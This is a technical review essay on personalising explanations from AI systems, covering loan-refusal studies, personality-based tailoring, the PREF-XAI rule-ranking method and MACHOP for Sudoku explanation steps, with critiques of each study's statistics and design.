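None of the respondents in these studies had just been refused a loan. Ramon and colleagues described a person, such as a woman called Vero who was shown an advertisement based on her browsing, and asked respondents which explanation they would prefer in her place. They relied on people's tendency to assume that others share their tastes, but acknowledge that people sometimes decide differently for others. A real applicant may be angry or short of money, and may read a message that a paid survey worker would skim. How a question is asked can also change the answer.

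A conjoint analysis can only weigh the attributes that researchers include. This one had no attribute for tone or whether an applicant could realistically make the suggested change. The open comments that Ahn and colleagues collected include concerns that such a list can miss. Six participants wanted explanations that did not sound "cold or sarcastic", and 15 expressed dissatisfaction, particularly with the use of demographic data. Interviews before a choice experiment could identify such concerns, and the experiment could then measure how much they matter to a larger group.

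Finally, the choices do not show whether people understood the explanations. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI system. They found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but counterfactuals made their decisions more accurate. In interviews for *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 11 people preferred explanations that listed important features, but 7 of them had performed better with examples of similar cases.

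### Can personality predict the right explanation?

The differences described so far are between situations. Tailoring explanations to individuals makes sense only if people in the same situation need or want different ones, and a designer can tell who needs or wants which.

Ramon and colleagues looked for one such difference using the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. People with higher scores preferred specific inputs more strongly in all the loan conditions, but not for advertisements.

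This effect is real but would rarely change what a lender should send. For a refused mortgage, the weights imply that a person with an average test score would choose specific inputs over general ones 79 per cent of the time. This rises to 89 per cent for someone one standard deviation above the average and falls to 64 per cent for someone one standard deviation below, so specific inputs are the better choice for both.

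The average weights may hide larger differences between respondents. Format weights near zero could mean that nobody cared about the format, or that half the respondents strongly liked counterfactuals and half strongly disliked them. The published tables include the average weights and the effect of the test score, but not how much weights varied between individuals.

Comments in the study by Ahn and colleagues suggest that there are groups with opposing preferences. Seventeen people wrote that they liked being compared with similar people, and on average they ranked the two explanations based on similar cases first and second, although one of these was the least popular type in the whole sample. Fourteen others disliked being compared with other people, and their favourite was the counterfactual. People wrote these comments to justify rankings they had just made, so the match between comments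 and rankings is partly to be expected, but the two groups' rankings did differ sharply.

Demographics predicted these preferences poorly. Ahn and colleagues estimated chains of influence from personal traits to ratings, using coefficients for which 0 means no link and 1 means a very strong one. Younger people were more likely to avoid decisions (0.14), people who avoid decisions felt less able to make sense of the information (−0.11), and people who felt less able were more likely to find one type of case-based explanation useful (−0.10). Multiplying the three coefficients shows that age had an effect of only about 0.0015 through this chain. Some traits were also linked directly to ratings. For example, people with more education tended to find complete explanations more understandable. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) found no significant groups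 of users whose demographics matched their preferred type of explanation.

The best results in favour of tailoring explanations to personality come from a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm and gives students hints. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) compared 24 students who read explanations of why they received the hints with 17 who had none. The two groups learned about equally well, gaining 49 and 45 per cent of the possible improvement between two tests. But students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. Students who do not much enjoy effortful thinking (those low in "need for cognition") spent less time looking at the explanations.

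The finding about conscientiousness is fragile. The researchers tested about 11 traits separately, and the p-value for conscientiousness was 0.035. Even if none of the traits mattered, 11 independent tests would have a 43 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, built on these results. They recruited students who were low in both traits and changed the system so that the first page of the explanations opened automatically with each hint. Students who tried to close the explanations within 27 seconds saw a message encouraging them to stay. The 20 students who used the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for 16 students who used the original. They achieved 70 per cent of the possible improvement, compared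 with 20 per cent for the original group. Seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it, so the automatic opening probably accounted for most of the difference.

This result measures learning rather than liking. Students tended to find the new version more distracting, although that difference was not significant. The gap in learning was almost three standard deviations, which is so large that it needs replication in a bigger sample. The experiment also included no students with high scores on the two traits. If they too would learn more when explanations open automatically, the program should do this for everyone, and there would be no need to measure personality.

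Work on music recommendations gives some reason to suspect this. In one experiment, where people had to click a button to see explanations, the explanations made those low in need for cognition more confident in the playlists they created. Conati and colleagues report that the effect of this trait disappeared in a follow-up where the explanations were always visible.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, argue that tailoring explanations to users' traits may be a "rabbit hole". They gave 149 people up to 20 minutes to check online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The system highlighted the words that most influenced each label. The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted how much people engaged with the system, trusted it and understood it.

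Only age and openness to new ideas predicted how well participants answered questions about the system, and age and personality together explained about 11 per cent of the variation. A person 20 years older would score about one point lower out of 15. More open people scored lower too. They also tended to trust the system less, which the researchers found so counter-intuitive that they suspect their short personality questionnaire measured something else. Participants' perceived understanding was almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.01), which is a reason for caution about the study by Ahn and colleagues, who measured only perceived understanding.

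Nimmo and colleagues suspect that researchers study traits partly because data on them are easy to collect. Even if traits were reliably linked to understanding, knowing that older people understand less would not tell a designer what to show them. However, everyone here saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot rule out that some people would have understood a different kind better, which is what tailoring assumes.

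Testing that assumption requires comparing different explanations across different types of people. Cau and Spano studied participants with high or low need for cognition, who used one of four types of explanation or none. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. But dividing 288 people by trait and by six forms of assistance leaves about 24 in each combination, too few to detect a modest advantage of one explanation for one type of person.

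Even if such advantages exist, a system has to identify the people who would benefit without giving each one a personality test. Conati, Verbert and colleagues describe early attempts in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*. Software could classify students' reading proficiency as high or low with 68 per cent accuracy after tracking their eyes for 30 seconds. It could classify conscientiousness with 85 per cent accuracy from two minutes of their actions in the tutoring program. It reached 67 per cent accuracy for need for cognition only after most of a session with the music recommender, too late to adapt the explanations in that session. At 68 per cent accuracy, about one person in three would get an explanation meant for someone else. A lender always knows whether it has refused a loan, and in the choice experiments that decision affected the popularity of counterfactuals far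 more than any measured trait affected the choice of explanation.

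## Credit and churn predictions: ranking a few rules

Personality and demographics did little to predict which explanation a person would choose. A designer can instead ask each person for a few judgements and infer individual weights from the answers. Greco and colleagues propose a method, PREF-XAI, that does this with if-then rules. The user orders a few rules, and software finds weights that fit this order and uses them to rank all the rules. The researchers tested it on predictions of customer churn (which customers would leave a bank or a telecoms company) and credit risk for home equity loans.

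### From one prediction to a list of rules

In each test, a neural network made the predictions. The researchers first replaced the outcomes in the training data with the network's own predictions, so that the rules would describe the network rather than what customers did. They split numerical inputs into three or four ranges, and software searched for combinations of conditions that always came with the same prediction. For a new customer, the method keeps every rule that fits the customer and ends in the network's prediction. Many rules can fit, because different combinations of conditions often describe nearly the same customers.

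Allowing no exceptions stops a rule from contradicting the network on the training data. Greco and colleagues write that this guarantees perfect fidelity to the network, but it does not show which inputs the network relied on. Suppose customers with low balances also hold few products. The network may use only the balance, yet a rule that mentions only the products could have no exceptions. A user who likes reading about products would then get that rule and learn little about how the network works.

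### From a ranking to a set of weights

PREF-XAI scores each rule with an additive utility function:

U(r) = (weights of the inputs that r mentions) + w_s × support + w_c × confirmation − w_l × length

Support is the share of all training cases that fit both the rule's conditions and its outcome. Confirmation is the share of cases with that outcome that fit the conditions, minus the share of other cases that fit them. Length is the number of conditions divided by the largest number possible. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

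The user never sees these weights, but each step in the ranking excludes some weightings. Robust ordinal regression methods work with all the remaining weightings instead of choosing one at the start.

A smaller version with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose Ana, the refused loan applicant, cares only about how many refused applicants a rule fits and how many of its conditions she could change. She ranks rule A first, B second and C third, and has not seen D.

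| Rule | Share of refused applicants it fits | Share of its conditions Ana could change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Let w be the weight of the first column and 1 − w the weight of the second. A scores higher than B only if w is above 0.25, and B scores higher than C as long as w is below 1. Any w between 0.25 and 1 therefore reproduces her ranking.

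PREF-XAI has two main ways of choosing one weighting from such a range. The first looks for the largest margin, using a linear programme (a standard method for finding the best value of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums):

maximise ε, subject to U(r₁) ≥ U(r₂) + ε, U(r₂) ≥ U(r₃) + ε, and so on down the ranking

The solution makes the narrowest gap between neighbouring rules as wide as possible. In Ana's case, the gap between A and B is 0.8w − 0.2, and the gap between B and C is 0.4 − 0.4w. The narrower gap is widest when the two are equal, at w = 0.5.

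The second way is to average all the weightings that fit. With a dozen weights there is no simple midpoint, so the software takes a random walk through the permitted region, collects 10,000 weightings and calculates their mean. For Ana, the mean is 0.625, halfway between 0.25 and 1.

The choice of w determines whether Ana gets A or D. At w = 0.5, D scores 0.65 and A scores 0.60, so she would get D. At w = 0.625, A scores 0.65 and D scores 0.61, so she would get A. Her answers don't establish which of the two she prefers, but they do establish that she prefers D to B, because D scores higher than B at every permitted w. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls this a necessary preference.

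### A worked example with a tumour

Greco and colleagues illustrate the method with breast cancer data. The network classifies a tumour as benign, and their table lists 15 rules that fit it (the text mentions 16). Instead of asking a person, they simulated a user by drawing 12 weights at random. They then used these weights to rank ten of the rules:

r3, r6, r9, r7, r12, r10, r8, r14, r0, r2

The linear programme received only this ranking and produced its own weights. It gave the most weight to uniformity of cell size (0.227), normal nucleoli (0.192), confirmation (0.180) and uniformity of cell shape (0.143). These are the resulting scores of the top three rules, which differ from the sums by up to 0.001 because of rounding:

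| Rule | Inputs mentioned | Weights of the inputs | Confirmation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r5 | Cell size, bare nuclei, nucleoli | 0.227 + 0 + 0.192 | 0.180 × 0.798 | 0.563 |
| r3 | Cell size, cell shape, bare nuclei | 0.227 + 0.143 + 0 | 0.180 × 0.852 | 0.524 |
| r11 | Clump thickness, cell size, nucleoli | 0.038 + 0.227 + 0.192 | 0.180 × 0.301 | 0.512 |

The user never ranked r5, but it comes first because it combines cell size and nucleoli, two inputs that the ranking suggests are important. The user put r6 above r7. Apart from a small difference in how many cases they fit, these rules differ only in that r6 mentions nucleoli where r7 mentions mitoses, so nucleoli must matter more than mitoses. Similar comparisons suggest that cell size is important. Rule r3 also mentions cell size, but it has cell shape in place of nucleoli.

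This was the right answer for the simulated user, whose true weights give r5 a score of 0.326, r11 0.323 and r3 0.309. But it did not follow from the ranking alone. Suppose a user cares only about which inputs a rule mentions, with weights in these proportions: cell size 20, cell shape 18, nucleoli 16, mitoses 8, adhesion 6, clump thickness 3, epithelial cell size 2, bare nuclei 2 and chromatin 1. This user would put the ten rules in the same order, but r3 would score 40, r11 39 and r5 38.

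### The right order for the wrong reasons

The method reproduced the ranking of the ten rules perfectly, but many of its weights were far from the true ones.

| Weight | True | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | 0.157 | 0 |
| Cell size | 0.153 | 0.227 |
| Nucleoli | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Cell shape | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Support | 0.114 | 0 |
| Mitoses | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Adhesion | 0.096 | 0.124 |
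| Clump thickness | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Epithelial cell size | 0.025 | 0 |
| Bare nuclei | 0.025 | 0 |
| Chromatin | 0.009 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0.003 | 0.180 |

This user's actual weights were largest for brevity and smallest for confirmation, but the inferred weights indicate that the user cares a lot about confirmation and not at all about support or brevity.

Greco and colleagues consider the mix-up of support and confirmation unproblematic because the two measures are often strongly correlated. The link is even closer in their set-up because the rules have no exceptions. A benign rule never fits a malignant case, so the second part of the confirmation formula is zero, and confirmation equals support divided by the share of benign cases, about 0.645 here. For r5, this gives 0.515 ÷ 0.645 = 0.798. The true weights of 0.114 for support and 0.003 for confirmation therefore rank the rules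 exactly as weights of 0 and 0.077 would. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable, because no one could distinguish the two pairs using a ranking of these rules.

The largest-margin method always selects confirmation over support in this situation. Confirmation varies more between rules, so it needs less weight to have the same effect, and the method can use the saved weight to widen the gaps.

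The length penalty disappeared for a related reason. There are nine inputs, so each condition adds one ninth of the length penalty to the score, along with the weight of its input. A penalty of 0.157 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 0.017 from the weight of each input. The penalty also cancels out when two rules are equally long. Among the ten rules, the only neighbours of different lengths were r14, with three conditions, and r0, with two. The user preferred r14, so a penalty could only have narrowed the gap between their scores.

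Wrong weights do little harm if the software uses them only to rank the rules for this tumour. But a doctor would hardly want to rank ten rules for every patient, and wrong weights matter more if the doctor relies on them again for the next case. Suppose the next tumour is malignant. Only about 35.5 per cent of cases are, so confirmation is now support divided by 0.355. The influence of support on the score would rise from 0.28 to 0.51 with the inferred weights, but only from 0.119 to 0.122 with the true ones. The software would then favour, much more strongly than this user does, rules that fit many cases.

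They also matter if someone takes the weights to describe the user. For example, a lender might tell its designers that applicants do not mind long explanations, even though the data could not have shown that they do.

Corrente, Greco and colleagues warn in *Robust Ordinal Regression* that choosing only one of several compatible sets of parameters could be considered "arbitrary and meaningless". One remedy is to show a few that disagree. In *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding*, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021) describe how to find a small set of utility functions compatible with the answers. Whenever compatible functions disagree about which of two options ranks higher, the set contains at least one function favouring each option.

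Their example ranks ten countries on five measures of democracy, based on three preferences stated by an imaginary analyst. Three functions were enough, and one of them puts Malaysia above Singapore only because Malaysia scores higher for political participation. An analyst who finds that reason unconvincing has learned something about their own preferences and can add another comparison. For the tumour, this approach could show the user that r5 or r3 might come first, depending on how much nucleoli matter compared with cell shape. The software could then ask about that pair directly. Arcidiacono and colleagues had not yet tested whether seeing several functions helps people or confuses them.

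### A correlation that is too low

Greco and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well the inferred ranking matched the true one. Tau is the share of rule pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. For the tumour example, they report a tau of 0.41, which would mean the two rankings order nearly 30 per cent of the pairs differently.

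The two printed rankings are much closer than that:

Inferred: r5, r3, r11, r6, r9, r7, r12, r4, r10, r8, r13, r14, r0, r1, r2

True: r5, r11, r3, r6, r9, r7, r12, r10, r4, r13, r8, r14, r0, r1, r2

The two rankings differ only in three swaps of neighbouring rules: r3 with r11, r4 with r10, and r8 with r13. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs, so tau is (102 − 3) ÷ 105 = 0.94. Using the rule numbers in the formula instead of the ranks, so that r11 counts as eleventh, gives exactly the published figure of 0.4095. This is probably how the error occurred. If the same code produced the correlations for the three main datasets, those may be too low as well.

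The comparison of the weights has the opposite problem. Tau is 0.30, which the printed weights confirm. The method put 37 pairs in the right order and 19 in the wrong order, and tied the other ten at zero. The paper calls this "substantial alignment". It also gives the true weights of nucleoli and cell shape as 0.192 and 0.143, but those are the inferred weights. The true weights are 0.139 and 0.118.

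### Results on the three datasets

For the main experiments, the researchers generated many simulated users in the same way and had each one rank a random sample of the rules for a customer. The method's top five and top ten rules overlapped strongly with the true ones. Averaging sampled weightings usually worked slightly better than choosing the weighting with the largest margin.

A third option gave the user every rule that came first under at least one sampled weighting. It did worse on this measure, which puts it at a disadvantage. The overlap is the number of rules that two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules across the two. If the same rule came first in every sample, this option would return only that rule, and its overlap with the true top five could not exceed 0.2. An applicant who wants one good explanation might still be satisfied with that rule.

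Greco and colleagues also counted how many unranked rules the method placed above the user's favourite among the ranked ones.

| Dataset | Average of sampled weightings | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| Telecoms customers | 4.60 | 5.37 |
| Home equity loans | 3.01 | 3.54 |

They present this as the method's ability to discover new rules and suggest the largest margin for users who want as many alternatives as possible. However, a random sample will usually miss some of the best rules. If a user ranks 10 random rules out of 65, on average 5 of the other 55 will be better than the best of the 10. Discovering more rules is an advantage only if the user would actually prefer them. The largest margin generally matched the true rankings less well, so some of its additional discoveries may be mistakes.

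The researchers recommend that users rank between 7 and 12 rules. Longer rankings improved the results until about 12 to 14 rules, but take more effort. The researchers had to weigh this effort without measuring it, because simulated users do not get tired. Someone comparing ten rules with three conditions each may well rank the first few carefully and the rest almost at random. In the tumour example, ranking ten of the 15 rules also left only five for the method to sort.

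### What simulated users can and cannot show

Every simulated user ranked rules with the same formula that the method then fitted to the ranking. Researchers who reconstruct hidden quantities from measurements, such as an object's shape from the waves it reflects, call this an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines the term as using one model both to create test data and to interpret them. An earlier textbook had warned against this because it almost guarantees success.

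Wirgin partly defends the practice because it can expose problems that have several solutions. One example is locating a mirror from a single measurement of a reflected wave. Even with a perfect model, infinitely many positions fit the data, and a second measurement at another frequency is needed to find the right one. The tumour example is informative for the same reason. The method could not recover the weights for support and length even though the formula was exactly right and the user made no errors, so there is no reason to expect it to do better with real people.

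Good results are less informative. They show that the software works and that a short ranking contains enough information to find most of the best rules if people's preferences follow the formula, but not that preferences do follow it. For example, an additive formula cannot represent a preference a doctor might have for cell size or cell shape but not both. If the doctor's ranking contradicts the formula, no weighting will reproduce it, and the designer has to ask for a new ranking or accept some errors. It is worse if the ranking happens to fit the formula anyway. Wirgin shows that interpreting data from a curved relationship with a straight-line model can produce a single, precise answer that is wrong.

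The simulated users also cared at least a little about every input, because the researchers drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. Many people may care about one or two inputs and ignore the rest. Since the simulated users had no task to perform, the experiments did not test whether the chosen rules would help anyone spot a wrong prediction. Greco and colleagues call for studies with human decision-makers.

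Experiments with people cast doubt on the formula's length penalty, which the researchers included to reflect "a general user preference for shorter, more interpretable explanations". Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) tested this preference in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* by asking crowd workers which of two rules was more plausible. In 1,002 judgments, people tended to favour longer rules in two of the four datasets, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.37 between length and plausibility. Length made no significant difference in the other two.

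Part of this preference seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Adding a condition with "and" can only reduce the number of cases a rule fits, but some people read "and" as adding cases. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only workers who passed a test of what "and" means. The first correlation fell from 0.20 to −0.03 and the second from 0.37 to 0.28. With the test, failure rates rose from 11 to 31 per cent and from 13 to 44 per cent, so the remaining workers may have differed in other ways too. A method that learns from rankings would also learn such misreadings.

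PREF-XAI can still favour long rules despite a length penalty, because each additional condition adds the weight of another input. The simulated user in the tumour example had a large length penalty but ranked every rule with three conditions above every rule with two. The weight on length is therefore a poor guide to whether a user wants short explanations, even when the method estimates it correctly.

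### Changing the words instead of the rule

PREF-XAI selects from finished rules without rewording them, whereas the method in Mahya and Fürnkranz's *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) can replace terms within a rule. It needs a network of related concepts, in which "PhD", for example, belongs to "higher education". Each user has a weight between 0 and 1 for every concept. For each condition in a rule, the software uses the term with the highest weight, chosen from the original term and the broader concepts above it.

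One example rule predicts a high income for people who have a PhD and work more than 65 hours a week. For a user who prefers general terms, "higher education" has a weight of 0.9 and "overtime" has 0.85, so the rule uses those terms, and its preference score is their average weight, 0.875. An expert with weights of 0.7 for "PhD" and 0.9 for "more than 65 hours" sees the original wording, which scores 0.8. The software multiplies the preference score by a measure of how well the rule predicts the outcome, and keeps rules whose result is above a threshold.

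The method assumes that the weights are already known, whereas PREF-XAI infers them. Mahya and Fürnkranz asked ChatGPT, rather than people, to rate how familiar and useful each concept was, telling it to imagine that it was, for instance, an experienced cardiologist or a patient with no medical training. A designer could instead have real patients rank a few differently worded rules and infer the weights from their rankings.

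On five datasets, tailoring raised the match with the simulated users' preferences and slightly lowered accuracy. For heart disease, the match for the first user rose from 0.225 to 0.496, and accuracy fell from 87.4 to 86.8 per cent. An increase in the match was to be expected, because it is measured with the same weights that guided the choice of words.

A better test of tailoring is whether users do better with their own explanations than with somebody else's. In the heart disease data, the first user's match with the second user's rules was only 0.230, so almost all of the improvement came from tailoring to the individual. In the hepatitis data, the match was 0.474 with the user's own rules, 0.460 with the other user's and 0.293 with the original ones, so nearly all of the improvement would have been available without knowing which user was reading.

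Rewording an explanation can also change its meaning. The same symptoms and test results mean that heart disease "is likely" in the version for medical experts, but that "you may be at risk of heart disease" in the version for patients. The patient version is easier to read, but its conclusion is weaker, and the accuracy figures do not measure this loss. Mahya and Fürnkranz warn that highly personalised explanations might hide important details. A patient who prefers the gentler wording could not tell what it left out.

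## Sudoku steps: choosing between two explanations

A user of PREF-XAI ranks rules from a finished list, but some decisions have far too many possible explanations to list. When software plans the shifts on a hospital ward, for example, many combinations of requests and staffing rules can explain why one nurse has to work a night. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018) describes methods for problems of this size, such as planning a trip or furnishing a room. The software builds new options as it goes and learns from the user's reactions to them. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to explanations and used Sudoku puzzles to test it on people.

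### Two proofs of the same digit

In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three block of the grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9. An explanation step consists of some facts (digits already in the grid), some constraints (the rule for a particular row, column or block) and the new digit that follows from them. Foschini and colleagues show two explanations of why a certain cell must contain a 6:

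- **Eight facts and one constraint:** the other eight cells in the block already contain all the other digits.
- **Four facts and three constraints:** the row needs a 6. The other two blocks that it crosses already have one, so the 6 must go in this block, where the row's other two cells contain a 7 and a 2.

The second explanation is smaller, with seven elements instead of nine, but the researchers consider the first easier to understand. Choosing the smallest explanation was common in earlier work, and they used this approach as their baseline.

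Both explanations are proofs, because any other digit in the cell would lead to a contradiction. Tailoring can therefore change which proof the user sees without weakening the conclusion, just as the gentler wording did not weaken the conclusion given to heart patients. However, a proof shows only that the digit follows from the rules, not how the software found it.

### One answer, one update

The weights in this method's additive formula are costs per fact, per constraint and so on, so the explanation with the lowest total is the best. Learning them takes a loop of four steps:

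1. The software takes a partly solved puzzle and builds two explanations.
2. The user picks the better one or indicates no preference.
3. If the user picked one, the software updates the weights.
4. The software fills in a cell and returns to the first step with the new weights.

The update uses the difference between the two explanations:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (amount in the rejected explanation − amount in the chosen one)

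Suppose that facts and constraints both start with a weight of 1, and that the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, is 0.5. The starting weights favour the smaller explanation, by 7 to 9. The user prefers the one with eight facts and one constraint:

Facts: 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 8) = −1

Constraints: 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2

The negative weight is unusable because every additional fact would count as an improvement, and the software would look for explanations with as many facts as possible.

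Foschini and colleagues avoid such jumps by first dividing each feature by its larger value in the pair. The facts become 1 and 0.5 instead of 8 and 4, and the constraints become 0.33 and 1 instead of 1 and 3:

Facts: 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.75

Constraints: 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.33) = 1.33

These weights are usable, but one answer may not be enough to change what the user sees. The scaling depends on the pair, so the software cannot apply it while still searching for one. With the raw counts, the preferred explanation now has a weighted total of 0.75 × 8 + 1.33 × 1 = 7.33, and the rejected one, at 7, is still selected because its total is lower. A second identical answer would reverse the order, at 5.67 to 7. After four such answers, the weight for facts would reach zero. Scaling makes unusable weights less likely, but the published update rule sets no lower limit on the weights.

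The rule also makes the same change whether or not the answer was surprising. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) multiply the change by the probability that the current weights gave to the opposite answer. In the scaled example, the starting weights slightly favoured the user's choice, by 1.33 to 1.5, and gave the opposite answer a probability of 0.46. The weights would therefore move less than half as far, to 0.89 and 1.15. Defresne and colleagues also refit the weights to all the answers after each question. In a simulated task of configuring a computer, this combination left users 2.2 per cent short of their best option, compared with 7.7 per cent for the simpler rule.

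### Questions that waste an answer

Foschini and colleagues started from the Choice Perceptron, a method that Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017) introduced in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*. The first option in each question is the one that scores best under the current weights. The second balances scoring well against differing from the first. Only difference matters in the first question, but it counts for half in the second question and a tenth in the tenth, so the second option soon becomes little more than the one with the second-best score.

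This causes two problems. The first is that the runner-up is often plainly worse. If both explanations have one constraint, but one has eight facts and the other has nine, anyone who wants fewer of both will choose the one with eight. That choice is no evidence of how the user weighs facts against constraints, but the update still raises the weight for facts.

The other problem is that the two options can be too similar for the user to prefer one. Defresne and colleagues tested this in a simulated route-planning task. Their method sorts the possible routes into groups and takes the two options from randomly chosen groups. Without the groups, 98.3 per cent of pairs were very similar, and the share of "no preference" answers rose from 0.7 to 8 per cent. The final routes were 13.5 per cent worse than the best ones, compared with 0.5 per cent when the groups were used.

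MACHOP (Multi-Armed Choice Perceptron), developed by Foschini and colleagues, changes how the software builds the second explanation. First, this explanation must be better than the first in at least one feature, a condition called non-domination. As long as all the weights are positive, the first explanation must also be better in at least one feature, or it would not have had the lowest cost. Every question then involves a trade-off. The condition assumes that less of any feature is always better, so it does not suit a user who finds additional facts reassuring.

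Second, MACHOP gives more importance to some differences than to others. It borrows a formula from research on gamblers who must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts, and who have to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others:

importance of a feature = q + 2 × √(log(number of questions) ÷ N)

N is the number of earlier pairs that differed in this feature, and q is the share of those pairs in which the user chose the explanation with less of it. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for features that have rarely differed.

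Suppose the software has asked 20 questions. The two explanations differed in their number of row constraints in 16 of them, and the user chose the explanation with fewer in 12 of those. The importance of row constraints is 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. The number of column constraints differed only twice, and the user chose the explanation with fewer once, so their importance is 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95. The software will therefore tend to vary the column constraints in the next question. A feature that has never differed has infinite importance.

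### Results with simulated users

The researchers described each Sudoku explanation with 12 features, which distinguish, for example, between constraints that involve the explained cell and those that do not. They created ten simulated users with random weights between 0.01 and 100, who gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Each training session had 100 questions. The researchers also tested logic grid puzzles, in which clues reveal, for instance, which ghost haunts which house.

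The experiments measured relative regret, which is the extra cost of a method's explanations as a share of the lowest possible cost, calculated with the user's true weights. For Sudoku, average regret fell from 2.0 with the Choice Perceptron to 0.4 with MACHOP, so the explanations went from three times the lowest possible cost to 1.4 times. For logic grids, it fell from 3.8 to 0.9. These averages partly reflect a few very poor results. The worst result for logic grids was 27.4 with the Choice Perceptron and 3.8 with MACHOP.

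Both of MACHOP's changes seem to have helped. Non-domination lowered regret in seven of eight comparisons, and the importance formula then reduced it by about another 40 per cent for both kinds of puzzle.

MACHOP needed an average of 36 seconds to build each Sudoku question for these simulated users, but only 1.4 to 3 seconds for human participants. Foschini and colleagues attribute this to the random weights, which sometimes favour complicated explanations that take a long time to find.

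### Thirty people and 56 steps

Thirty people then trained both methods with up to 50 questions. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, each participant went through the 56 steps of a new puzzle and chose between the learned explanation and the smallest one. The table shows the average percentage of steps for which they chose each.

| Questions | MACHOP | Smallest | No preference | Choice Perceptron | Smallest | No preference |
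|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2 | 52.2 | 22.6 | 16.2 | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| 30 | 70.7 | 10.8 | 18.5 | 44.8 | 33.2 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 72.6 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 18.7 |

After 10 questions, both methods did worse than the baseline. If all the weights start at 1, as the paper suggests, the first explanations are close to the smallest ones, so the first ten answers probably made the explanations worse. This is not too surprising, because there are 12 weights to learn and the early questions favour large differences. A designer limited to ten questions would have done better here by skipping them and showing the smallest explanation.

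After 30 questions, participants clearly preferred MACHOP's explanations to the Choice Perceptron's. No participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's after 30 or 50 questions. How often participants chose MACHOP's explanation varied, however. After 30 questions, one participant chose it in only 30 per cent of steps and another in 91 per cent.

The study does not show that people needed individual weights. Perhaps nearly everyone likes explanations that use a single block, in which case one set of weights would suit them all. The researchers could have tested this by showing participants explanations based on somebody else's weights, or on the average of all 30. Three of the researchers had earlier proposed formulas that weigh several features of an explanation, and these might have been a stronger baseline than the smallest explanation.

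### How many questions are enough?

Each participant judged about 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes. Most of the pairs were for the evaluation. Training two methods took up to 100 pairs, and testing both three times on 56 steps took another 336. At 7 to 14 seconds per pair, 30 training questions would take roughly three and a half to seven minutes. That may be acceptable for a hospital planner who uses the software every day, but not for Ana, who wants to understand one refused loan.

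Other tasks require similar numbers of questions. Defresne and colleagues counted how many questions each method needed to bring simulated users within 10 per cent of their best option on average. For the computer configuration task, their own method needed 50, the Choice Perceptron needed 51, and an earlier method from *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) needed 62. For route planning, which had only five features, their method needed 20 and the Choice Perceptron needed 66.

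Asking more questions brings diminishing returns. Dragone and colleagues proved that the Choice Perceptron's average regret shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square root of the number of questions, provided that users are more likely to choose the better option. Halving such a bound takes four times as many questions. In the Sudoku study, the last 20 questions raised MACHOP's share by only two percentage points, and the Choice Perceptron's share fell. Foschini and colleagues suspect that the Choice Perceptron had relied too heavily on what it had already learned. A method should therefore have a stopping rule, but Defresne and colleagues list one for their own method as future work.

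### When earlier answers shape later questions

In MACHOP, each answer influences which explanations the user sees next. Because of this path dependence, someone who misreads an early pair may get a series of questions based on the wrong weights, and end up with different explanations from those they would have received without the mistake. If the software had chosen all the pairs in advance, the order of the answers would not affect the final weights, because the updates are simply added together.

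Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that choosing evenly matched pairs can systematically distort weights. They studied a popular marketing method that asks people how strongly they prefer one product to another, and picks pairs it expects to be almost equally attractive. Some pairs look evenly matched only because of errors in earlier answers. In a simulation with 1,000 respondents, a true weight of 10 came out as 11.8 on average (18 per cent too high), and a true weight of 100 as 111.6 (12 per cent too high). The bias grew over about the first 20 questions, which could be mistaken for people changing their minds. It disappeared when the researchers kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers.

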